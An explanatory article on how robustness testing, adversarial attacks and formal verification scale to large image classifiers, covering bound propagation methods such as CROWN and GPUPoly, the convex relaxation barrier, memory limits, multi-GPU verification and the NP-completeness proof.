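# How far robustness testing, attacks and verification scale to image classifiers with millions of parameters

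## What is being checked, and how large is an industrial-size network?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "stop sign". Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training on example pictures rather than on rules written by a programmer. They do well on ordinary pictures but can fail on slightly altered ones. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change almost invisible to a person could make a network return the wrong label. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) cites work in which light vandalism to a stop sign could cause an autonomous vehicle to miss it.

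A classifier is robust if small changes to its input don't change its answer. Researchers check this by testing the classifier, attacking it, or proving that it is robust. A proof is the most informative of the three but the hardest to obtain for a large network. A long-standing complaint is that the proofs cover toy networks, while industry uses much bigger ones. How fair this complaint is depends on what the proof establishes and how one measures network size.

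### Local robustness

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Programmers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The network uses them to compute a score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

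Layers of neurons lie in between. Each neuron computes one value. It multiplies each value v₁, v₂, … from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, the bias, to get z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b. It then applies a simple function to z, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a function of this kind, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters.

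Albarghouthi points out that proving a classifier correct outright is unrealistic, because nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat. Robustness is easier to define. Let F(x) be the label that the network gives to image x, and let ε be a chosen radius. The network is locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. These images make up the perturbation set. Distance is measured with a norm, such as ℓ∞, which gives the largest change to any single value, or ℓ2, which gives the Euclidean length of the whole change.

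Suppose the network correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever, and ε is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each of the photograph's 150,528 values may rise or fall by up to four steps. The picture still looks much the same to a person, but each value has nine options (fewer near its minimum or maximum). The perturbation set therefore holds about 9^150,528 storable pictures, a number with more than 143,000 digits, and local robustness requires the network to label every one of them "golden retriever".

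Local robustness is also a narrower property than the word "robust" suggests. It concerns a single photograph, so establishing it for one doesn't establish it for another. A norm only approximates human judgement of whether two pictures show the same thing, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists better distance measures among the field's open problems. Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct either, so a network that labels every image "cat" is useless but still robust on all of them.

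### What a test, an attack and a proof each establish

The margin helps to compare the three activities. It is the score of "golden retriever" minus the highest score among the other labels. The network is robust at this photograph if the smallest margin across the whole perturbation set is above zero.

A test runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the answers. It covers only those inputs, so a million passed tests on the retriever leave almost the entire set unexamined. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) stress this limit in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* when they explain why safety-critical uses call for more than testing. Testers therefore often pick inputs to satisfy a coverage criterion, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. According to Huang and colleagues, the result supports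 an assurance case, a structured argument for confidence, but does not provide a provable guarantee. Each test needs little more computation than one ordinary run of the network, so testing works on very large networks.

An attack deliberately searches for a failure. The usual method computes how the margin responds to each input value, moves all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats this many times without leaving the perturbation set. If the margin drops below zero, the attacker has found an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that picture and seeing the wrong label. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because a better attack might have succeeded.

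A verifier tries to prove that no failure exists by computing a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set at once. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes attack and verification as approaching the same target from two sides. Suppose the lowest margin that an attack finds is 0.3, while a verifier proves that the margin never falls below −0.2. The true minimum is somewhere between these numbers, so we don't yet know whether the network is robust on this perturbation set. A verified lower bound of 0.1 would prove that it is, while an attack that found a margin of −0.05 would prove that it isn't.

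### Sound, complete, and the two accuracies

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown", and the user then cannot tell whether the network is fragile or the verifier's estimate was too crude. A complete verifier would eventually settle the question, but in practice it runs under a time limit, and if it reaches that limit, the user still does not know whether the property holds.

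Some methods give a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small, stated probability of error. Li and colleagues call these methods probabilistic and give 99.9% as a typical confidence level. The methods that scale to the largest classifiers are probabilistic.

Two measures summarise a classifier's results across a set of test images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at a stated radius. Both count only correct answers, so a network that always answers "cat" gets no credit for images of anything else, even though no attack can change its answer.

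Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack changes the answer on 300 of these, so robust accuracy is 50%. A verifier proves that 350 of the remaining 500 are robust, so certified accuracy is 35%. The true share of images that are both correctly labelled and robust lies between 35% and 50%, because the 350 are proven robust and the attack has shown that the 300 are not. The other 150 are undecided. Some may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, and others may be robust even though the verifier could not prove it, but the gap between the two percentages does not show how many belong to each group.

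These bounds hold only if both figures refer to the same images, norm and radius, and only if the verifier is sound. The radius needs particular care. Huang and colleagues cite a network for MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a proof that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1 can push its test error above 5.8%. That is a certified accuracy of at least 94.2%, at a radius more than six times the 4/255 of the retriever example. This result is not evidence about photographs, because the digits can be changed far more before a person would call them different, and the network has far fewer inputs.

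### Three measures of size

The number of parameters, the usual measure of a network's size, is often the least informative one for verification. The number of neurons matters because many verifiers must analyze each one. The input dimension, which is the number of input values that may vary, matters because it sets the extent of the perturbation set. Huang and colleagues note that researchers have stated the difficulty of exact verification in terms of both hidden neurons and input dimensions.

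The table compares five cases. The first is a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The next are residual networks, or ResNets, in which shortcut connections carry values past some of the layers. The CIFAR versions classify images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a plainer and older design, classify full ImageNet photographs. The last is ViT-22B, which Google researchers described in 2023. It is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another.

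| Network | Parameters | Neurons | Input dimension |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu (one network) | about 13,000 | 300 | 5 |
| CIFAR ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | roughly 100,000 to 1 million | 3,072 |
| ResNet-50 | about 25.6 million | about 9 million | 150,528 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 13.6 million | 150,528 |
| ViT-22B | about 22 billion | about 300 million | 150,528 |

The ACAS Xu row and the parameter counts for the CIFAR networks and VGG-16 come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report of an annual contest between verifiers. The neuron range for CIFAR ResNets covers other networks of the same family. Li and colleagues mention about 100,000 neurons, and *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a 34-layer version with almost a million. The neuron figures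 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are counts of ReLU outputs in the standard design. ViT-22B uses a smoother function than ReLU, and its figure includes only the hidden values of its feed-forward layers.

The ratio of parameters to neurons varies widely between the layers of VGG-16. The first layer is convolutional, so it slides the same small filters across the whole image. It has 64 filters, each with 27 weights and a bias, or 1,792 parameters in total. Each filter produces a value at every one of the 224 by 224 positions, so the layer has 3.2 million neurons. One fully connected layer near the end of the network has about 103 million parameters, three quarters of the total, but only 4,096 neurons. A verifier whose running time or memory use depends on the number of neurons will therefore have difficulty at the start of VGG-16, even though almost none of the parameters are there.

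An even clearer example is the contest's benchmark built from two-level lattice networks, which includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-50. These networks have two inputs, many of their weights are zero, and their special structure is known to permit fast verification, so ranking problems by parameter count alone would wrongly place them among the hardest in the set.

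The number of input dimensions that can vary depends on the question being asked as well as on the network. The VGG-16 benchmark in the same contest ranges from changes to a single pixel up to changes to the entire image. A tool that handles only the single-pixel cases has worked on a network of 138 million parameters, but it has not solved anything like the retriever problem. Bigger images also give an ℓ∞ attacker more room at the same radius. If every value moves by 4/255, the Euclidean length of the whole change is about 0.87 for a CIFAR image and about 6.1 for an ImageNet photograph.

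### What "industrial-size" has meant

Scale has been a problem since the first tools. Huang and colleagues describe a 2010 method validated on networks with fewer than ten neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reported that earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their own method proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, and they could fairly call this an order-of-magnitude increase.

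A year later Huang and colleagues wrote that existing verification techniques were hard to use on "industrial scale DNNs" (deep neural networks) because of high computational complexity and the many dimensions and strong non-linearity of neural networks. They didn't define "industrial scale" with a number. Elsewhere in the survey they say that methods which compute approximate bounds could handle a few thousand hidden neurons, or up to 10,000, while state-of-the-art networks usually had at least several million, which is several hundred times as many or more.

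Even then, there were exceptions. According to the survey, one search-based verifier reached VGG-16, though it needed a lot of computation. Another could work with state-of-the-art networks as long as only a limited number of input dimensions varied. Neither had made the retriever problem routine to solve.

Saying that a method scales can mean four different things. The method may run on the network without exhausting the computer's memory. It may return an answer within the time allowed. The answer may be useful because it settles the question at a radius someone cares about. And the answer may hold for the deployed system, with its real hardware and software, as well as for the mathematical description of the network. Huang and colleagues distinguished two ways of failing to scale when they wrote that constraint-solving methods could not cope with state-of-the-art networks, while approximate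 methods could not achieve tight bounds. Methods of the first type return no answer for such networks, and those of the second type return one too weak to use.

Network size does not determine running time either. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that DeepPoly, an established verifier, needed around 29 hours for a single image on an 18-layer CIFAR ResNet. A year earlier, the GPUPoly paper had reported 34.5 milliseconds for a 34-layer ResNet, using a closely related analysis on graphics processors. The networks and hardware differ, so the ratio of the two times means little. Still, a claim that networks of some size are "out of reach" always applies to particular tools on particular machines, and it can quickly become outdated.

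*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden malicious behaviour in networks, puts the limit of formal verifiers at roughly 10 million parameters, beyond which they run out of time or return bounds that are much too loose. This is a second-hand judgement about a related problem, and the lattice networks show that no parameter count can be an exact limit. It is still a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary image classifiers, which have many neurons and many inputs.

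Industry does not always need large networks. Katz and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu networks as an early prototype intended to run on board aircraft. The aerospace company Collins contributed to the contest three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and the company presents them as a realistic use case for future avionics. A small network is enough to turn sensor readings into a single number. For such systems, the claim that verification cannot handle industrial networks is too broad.

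Size becomes a problem in perception, because networks that recognise objects in photographs typically have millions of parameters, and the largest have billions. The name of a design does not indicate its size. The vision transformers in one of the contest's benchmarks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about 300,000 times fewer than ViT-22B, and they label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR images correctly. For image classifiers, "industrial-size" is best taken to mean tens of millions of parameters or more, millions of neurons, and a full-size photograph as input, in which every value may change. The CIFAR ResNets have millions of parameters but meet none of these three criteria.

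## How does a verifier bound a network's output, and why do looseness and memory grow with size?

To bound the margin over a whole perturbation set, a verifier starts with limits on the input values and uses them to compute limits on every value in the first layer, then continues layer by layer to the output. This procedure is called bound propagation, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it as the dominant practical approach to verification.

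The limits are always valid, but they may be loose, meaning wider than the true range. If they are too loose, the verifier can't prove that a network is robust even when it is. Tighter methods track how the neurons depend on one another, which takes memory. Both looseness and memory use grow with the size of the network.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, stores just two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is its table of weights. Let W⁺ be the same table with the negative weights replaced by zero, and W⁻ the table with the positive weights replaced by zero. Then the limits on y are:

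l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b

u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b

The lower limit combines positive weights with the lowest possible inputs and negative weights with the highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. For a network with l layers of w neurons, Li and colleagues give the computation as O(lw²), which is the same growth rate as running the network. A verifier can therefore compute intervals for practically any classifier.

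Interval bounds are loose because they treat every neuron as independent of the others. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. Interval arithmetic puts the sum between −4 and 4, but y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A sum of 4 would require x₂ to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other.

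The error multiplies if the network repeats this layer. Applying the layer twice doubles each input, so the true range doubles every two layers, while the intervals double at every layer. After 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide, even though this network contains no ReLU. In general, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the interval width grows like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue) of the weight table with its minus signs removed. Here ρ is 2.

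### Linear bounds

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and the closely related DeepPoly avoid this error by substituting numbers only at the end. They write the output as a linear expression in the last layer's values, replace those values with expressions in the layer before, and continue backwards until only the input values are left. In the example, y₁ + y₂ becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂). The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, which gives the exact range from −2 to 2.

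For a whole network, the backward pass ends with a linear function that is never above the margin anywhere in the perturbation set:

a·x + c ≤ margin(x)

The lowest value of the left side is easy to compute. In the ℓ∞ norm, it occurs when every input shifts by ε in whichever direction lowers the expression, so the minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where x₀ is the original photograph and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of a replaces ‖a‖₁.

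At ε = 4/255, the subtracted term in this formula is the average absolute coefficient times about 48 for a CIFAR image and about 2,361 for an ImageNet photograph, which has 49 times as many input values. Coefficients differ between networks, so the actual terms may not differ by a factor of 49, but the ImageNet classifier needs much smaller coefficients to get the same lower limit.

### What happens at a ReLU

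Linear expressions pass through weighted sums without any error. ReLUs are the difficulty, because a ReLU isn't linear. If its input z is never positive within the perturbation set, its output is always 0. If z is never negative, the output is z. Both cases are exact. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a bend inside its range, and the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

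If the limits are l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line runs from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, so its equation is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line is at 0.75, so the verifier must allow for outputs that the neuron never produces at that input. In general, this gap is −ul/(u − l), which grows as the limits move away from zero on both sides.

Choosing the lower line's slope, α, also involves a compromise. Setting α = 0 makes the line exact for negative inputs but 3 too low at z = 3, while α = 1 makes it exact for positive inputs but 1 too low at z = −1. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, always used the upper line's slope. CROWN chooses α separately for each neuron, which yields larger certified radii.

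During the backward pass, the verifier uses the sign of each coefficient to choose between the lower and upper lines. To compute a lower limit on the margin, it uses the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. For an upper limit, it does the reverse.

Adding ReLUs to the earlier example shows how much they loosen the bounds. Let s = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is 0.5y + 1. Adding the two lines gives s ≤ 0.5(y₁ + y₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Interval bounds would give 4 and the true maximum is 2, so linear bounds remove half of the interval error.

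### How the gaps compound

Gaps add up across a layer, so the total can grow with the network's width. Suppose the margin depends on 1,000 unstable neurons, each with limits of −1 and 3 and a coefficient of −0.01. Each gap reduces the lower limit on the margin by at most 0.0075, but together they can reduce it by up to 7.5.

Depth adds a second effect, because the verifier needs limits on a neuron's input before it can draw the two lines. It computes these intermediate limits like the final one, with a backward pass from that neuron, so they include the looseness of all the earlier layers. If the true range is −1 to 3 but the computed limits are −2 and 6, the gap at zero is 1.5 instead of 0.75. Loose limits can also make a stable neuron look unstable. An input with a true range of 0.5 to 2.5 causes no error, but if the computed limits are −0.5 and 3.5, the gap is about 0.44. Salman, Yang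 and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this can be a particular problem for very deep networks.

A comparison in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* shows how much the intermediate limits matter. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the final output, while GPUPoly uses linear bounds throughout. On three normally trained networks with between 3,010 and 88,000 neurons, GPUPoly proved 20,695 of 25,352 correctly labelled images robust. CROWN-IBP scaled to these networks in the sense that it ran in a fraction of a millisecond per image, but it returned "unknown" for every image.

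### Adjusting the slopes: α-CROWN

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for the values that give the best final bound. In the example, the lower limit on s is the minimum of αy₁ + αy₂ = 2αx₁, which is −2α. With α = 1 the limit is −2, and with α = 0 it is 0, which is the true minimum.

A real network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and the best value of one depends on the others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjust all of them together with the gradient methods that engineers use for training. Writing L(x, α) for the linear function at the end of the backward pass, they look for

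the largest value, over all α in [0, 1], of the smallest value of L(x, α) over the perturbation set

The search may not find the best slopes, but every setting it tries gives a valid bound, so the user can stop whenever the bound is good enough or time runs out. Each step needs another pass through the network, however, and storing the slopes takes memory.

The main alternative is a linear program, which minimises the margin subject to all the linear inequalities at once. Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor (GPU) can be ten to a hundred times faster. It can also give a tighter bound than the linear programs that verifiers had been using, even though those programs have exact solutions. In a linear program, the intermediate limits are fixed, because making them adjustable would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN computes them from the slopes, so improving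 a slope in an early layer can tighten the limits in later layers, and therefore the relaxation.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of α improves the upper limit of 3 in the example, because the upper line has no adjustable slope. A linear program doesn't improve it either, because it allows an unstable neuron any output in the triangle above both 0 and z and below the upper line. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs have an input of 1, and each can output 1.5 within its triangle, for a total of 3.

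The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU over its range (a region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). A method that relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the limits on its input, therefore can't get tighter bounds than the triangle gives. Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly. Some verifiers instead solve the dual problem, a reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Salman and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the original relaxation. They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. α-CROWN also relaxes neurons one at a time, so it can approach the barrier but not pass it.

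Salman and colleagues tested how close existing tools come to the theoretical limit, and how close that limit is to the truth. They computed the best possible bound of this kind by solving separate linear programs for the limits on every hidden neuron and then for the output, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some of their results for two MNIST networks with just two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. One network was trained on adversarial examples and the other with a method that directly improves the provable bound.

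| Measure | Trained on adversarial examples | Trained for provable bounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Robust accuracy under attack | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Certified accuracy, exact solver with a one-hour limit | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| Certified accuracy, best single-neuron relaxation | 38.4% | 82.8% |
| Certified accuracy, fast linear bounds | 28.7% | 81.7% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the enormous extra computation raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points, which was still 46 points below the accuracy under attack. Although the exact solver ran out of time on some images, it proved far more images robust than the best relaxation did. Most of the gap between attack and proof on this network therefore comes from the relaxation, not from undiscovered adversarial examples. Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest radius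 at which each network is robust. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, attacks succeeded at a radius 1.5 to 5 times as large as the relaxations could certify.

The other column shows that the barrier harms some networks less than others. If a network is trained for provable bounds, even the fast method comes close to the exact answer. Faster linear bounds alone will not get that close for a classifier trained without regard to verification.

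### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately. In the example, y₁ and y₂ can't both be large, because |y₁| + |y₂| never exceeds 2. A multi-neuron relaxation considers the two ReLUs jointly, so it can add the inequality ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) ≤ 2, which gives the exact maximum. The established methods k-ReLU and PRIMA generate such inequalities throughout the network.

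*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier in another way. It still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it bounds the neuron's output using the separate values that feed it instead of only their weighted sum. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can't exceed 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can't exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these bounds also gives 2. In experiments on an established set of networks, a fast algorithm based on this idea did better than the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

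Multi-neuron inequalities take a lot of computation because there are many possible combinations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) considers inequalities in which each neuron of a group has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. A group of two neurons has 4 useful combinations, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72. Li and colleagues put the complexity of multi-neuron methods between O(lw³) and exponential in the number of neurons, depending on how many inequalities the user allows.

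Shmuel and Katz therefore generate joint inequalities for only a few neurons. Their method first computes ordinary linear bounds. It then uses a score to pick two or three neurons in a single layer whose relaxation seems to lose the most precision, and derives joint inequalities for them. Finally, it uses linear programs to tighten the bounds on the rest of the network. In a demonstration network with five hidden neurons, DeepPoly's lower bound on the output was −0.15, too low to prove that the output is never negative. Adding eight joint inequalities raised the bound to 0.1, which proved it.

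They tested the method inside Marabou, an established verifier, on 344 robustness questions with a time limit of 235 minutes each. It solved 301, compared with 202 for Marabou with DeepPoly bounds. Their own version of a full multi-neuron method, which treats nearly all neurons, solved only 94, mostly because it ran out of time. On one network, however, the full method solved all 36 questions and the partial one solved 29, and on many easy questions plain DeepPoly was faster than either.

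These results support the idea that a few well-chosen joint inequalities are worth the extra computation, but they are weak evidence about large classifiers, because all six networks were MNIST classifiers with between 280 and 800 hidden neurons. As a network grows, the number of inequalities stays constant, but each one takes more computation. It is also unclear whether two or three neurons would make much difference among a million. Some looseness is unavoidable in any case. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

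### Why memory runs out

Interval bounds need two numbers per neuron, while linear bounds need a row of coefficients per neuron during the backward pass, with one coefficient for each value in the layer the pass has reached. The rows for all the neurons in a layer form a matrix, and when the pass reaches the input, this matrix has one column for each input value in the image.

The first block of ResNet-50 contains a layer of 56 by 56 positions with 64 values at each, or 200,704 neurons. A dense coefficient matrix from this layer back to the 150,528 inputs has about 3.0 × 10¹⁰ entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 121 GB for the lower bounds, and the upper bounds need another 121 GB. Each matrix is more than a thousand times larger than all 25.6 million parameters of ResNet-50, which take up about 0.1 GB.

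Doubling an image's height and width quadruples both the inputs and the neurons in a convolutional layer, so the dense matrix relating them becomes 16 times as large, while the layer's filters don't change.

Computation also grows quickly. For a network with n layers of at most N neurons, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* gives DeepPoly's time complexity as O(n²N³). Moving the coefficients back through one layer is a matrix multiplication, which takes on the order of N³ operations, and the verifier starts a new backward pass from every layer. An ordinary training step, by contrast, sends a single quantity backwards from the final layer.

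### Sparsity, chunks and GPUPoly

Most entries in the ResNet-50 matrix are zero, because a neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. The values that affect a neuron form its dependence set, a term from the GPUPoly paper. The set's width W starts at 1, and each step back through a layer with filter width f and stride s (the distance the filter moves between positions) changes it to (W − 1)s + f.

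For the layer of 200,704 neurons, the first step back goes through a filter of width 1, so W stays at 1. A pooling layer with width 3 and stride 2 raises W to 3, and the first convolution, with width 7 and stride 2, raises it to 11. Each neuron therefore depends on 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 input values. Storing only those entries reduces the matrix from 121 GB to about 0.3 GB. The saving shrinks with depth because the patches grow. Well before the end of ResNet-50, they cover the whole photograph and the rows are dense again.

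Processing the neurons in batches also reduces peak memory. Each neuron's row of coefficients can be computed independently, so the verifier can compute one batch of rows, keep the resulting bounds and discard the coefficients before starting the next. A dense row over the 150,528 inputs takes about 0.6 MB, so 10,000 rows fit into about 6 GB. The total amount of computation stays the same.

GPUPoly combined both techniques in 2020 and added a third. A quick interval pass first identifies neurons that are certainly stable. Their ReLUs cause no error, so the verifier can leave them out of the backward pass. GPUPoly handled a residual network with 34 layers and 967,000 neurons on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, even though it stores each coefficient as a pair of numbers to cover rounding errors, which doubles its memory needs. Dense implementations built on standard software ran out of memory on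 networks of about 170,000 neurons.

The 34.5 milliseconds for that network is the median time for CIFAR images at a radius of 8/255. The network had been through certified training, so it had few unstable neurons. It correctly labelled only 356 of 1,000 test images, and GPUPoly proved 229 of those 356 robust, for a certified accuracy of 22.9%. When the shortcut for stable neurons failed, a single image could take orders of magnitude longer than the median.

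The effect of training is even clearer in an 18-layer network from the same experiments. With certified training, the median verification time was 16.9 milliseconds. With adversarial training, the same design on the same GPU took 397 seconds, more than 20,000 times as long. The adversarially trained network was also tested at a much smaller radius, 1/500. That is about half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so the perturbation set contains no other picture that an ordinary image file could store. GPUPoly proved 648 of 823 correctly labelled images robust at this radius. It could therefore compute tight bounds on more than half a million neurons for a network without certified training, but only at a radius too small to matter for photographs.

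### Dividing the work between GPUs

If one GPU has too little memory, one remedy is to use several. Companies already train large models on multiple GPUs, and in June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two of the training techniques to verification. They worked with the software behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition from 2021 to 2024.

Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the coefficient matrices among GPUs, so each GPU does part of every calculation. The main test used a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion parameters. Using two GPUs instead of one nearly halved the peak memory on each, from 26,826 MB to 13,513 MB.

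Splitting layers across GPUs can loosen the bounds in deeper networks. A verifier needs intermediate bounds for the ReLUs inside the divided layers, and computing them with linear bounds would require constant communication between the GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for these neurons instead. On MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, the resulting output bounds matched the single-GPU bounds almost exactly for two layers, but differed by up to 5.64 for four layers and 792 for six. All the bounds were still sound, but a lower bound that is hundreds of units too low can't prove that a typical margin is positive. The main test, which halved memory use, avoided this problem because its network was shallow.

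Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. Before each layer, every GPU assembles the complete weight matrix, performs the usual calculation and discards all but its own share. The arithmetic doesn't change, and the bounds matched the single-GPU results bit for bit. Memory savings were smaller, because each GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. On wide, fully connected networks, peak memory fell by 34 to 39%, for example from 14,759 to 9,782 MB for four layers of 8,192 neurons. Adding GPUs would reduce only the memory that holds weights.

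For many verification tasks, the weights take up only a tiny part of the memory. When bounds alone don't settle a question, the verifier splits it into cases and bounds many of them at once. α-CROWN then stores a separate slope for every combination of neuron, bounded quantity and case in the batch. In one MNIST network, the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs slightly raised peak memory on each, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB, because assembling them took extra memory. A residual network for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 labels, had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, and dividing the weights again saved no memory.

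By the same arithmetic, a single set of slopes for an ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 would take up 36 MB if all of its roughly 9 million ReLU neurons were unstable. Comparing one label with each of the other 999 ImageNet labels, using a separate set of slopes for each, would take about 36 GB. Case splitting and the slopes for the intermediate limits would add to this. Stable neurons need no slopes, so the real figure depends on the network and the radius. Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider dividing the slopes between GPUs to be the critical next step, but they have not yet done so. All of their experiments used just two GPUs.

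## Why can an exact answer take exponentially long?

When bounds leave a question undecided, a complete verifier has to work out what the unstable neurons do. An unstable ReLU can be either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to its input. Each unstable neuron therefore doubles the number of possible combinations, and ten neurons have 1,024. No known exact method always avoids this doubling, and complexity theory gives a reason to think none exists.

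### What the theory proves

One can frame verification as a search for a bad input, meaning one within set limits that makes the network's output meet a given condition. For the retriever photograph, the condition is that another label, say "cat", scores at least as high as "golden retriever". The network is robust within those limits if no such input exists for any of the other 999 labels.

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An algorithm is "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Researchers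 have searched for such an algorithm for decades without finding one, and most believe that none exists.

Katz and colleagues' claim of NP-completeness was right, but their proof had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired them. Katz and colleagues had used the bad input itself as the certificate, without showing that such an input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. For any given pattern, every neuron is a linear function of the input, so a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether some input fits the pattern and meets the condition. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the right pattern. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

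The other half of the proof turns a logical formula into a network. Take this formula with four variables, each of which is true or false:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula of this type true is a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, small pieces of network can compute the logic:

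not(x) = 1 − x

or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The "or" piece outputs 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the outputs for the three bracketed clauses to get the number of true clauses, so the formula has a solution if and only if the network can output 3. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 3. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) makes the second clause false and gives 2.

Network inputs can be any real numbers, however, so the construction must also rule out values such as 0.5. The piece that Katz and colleagues designed for this purpose didn't work. It was meant to accept only inputs within a small distance ε of 0 or 1, but it also accepted 2ε. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

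bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

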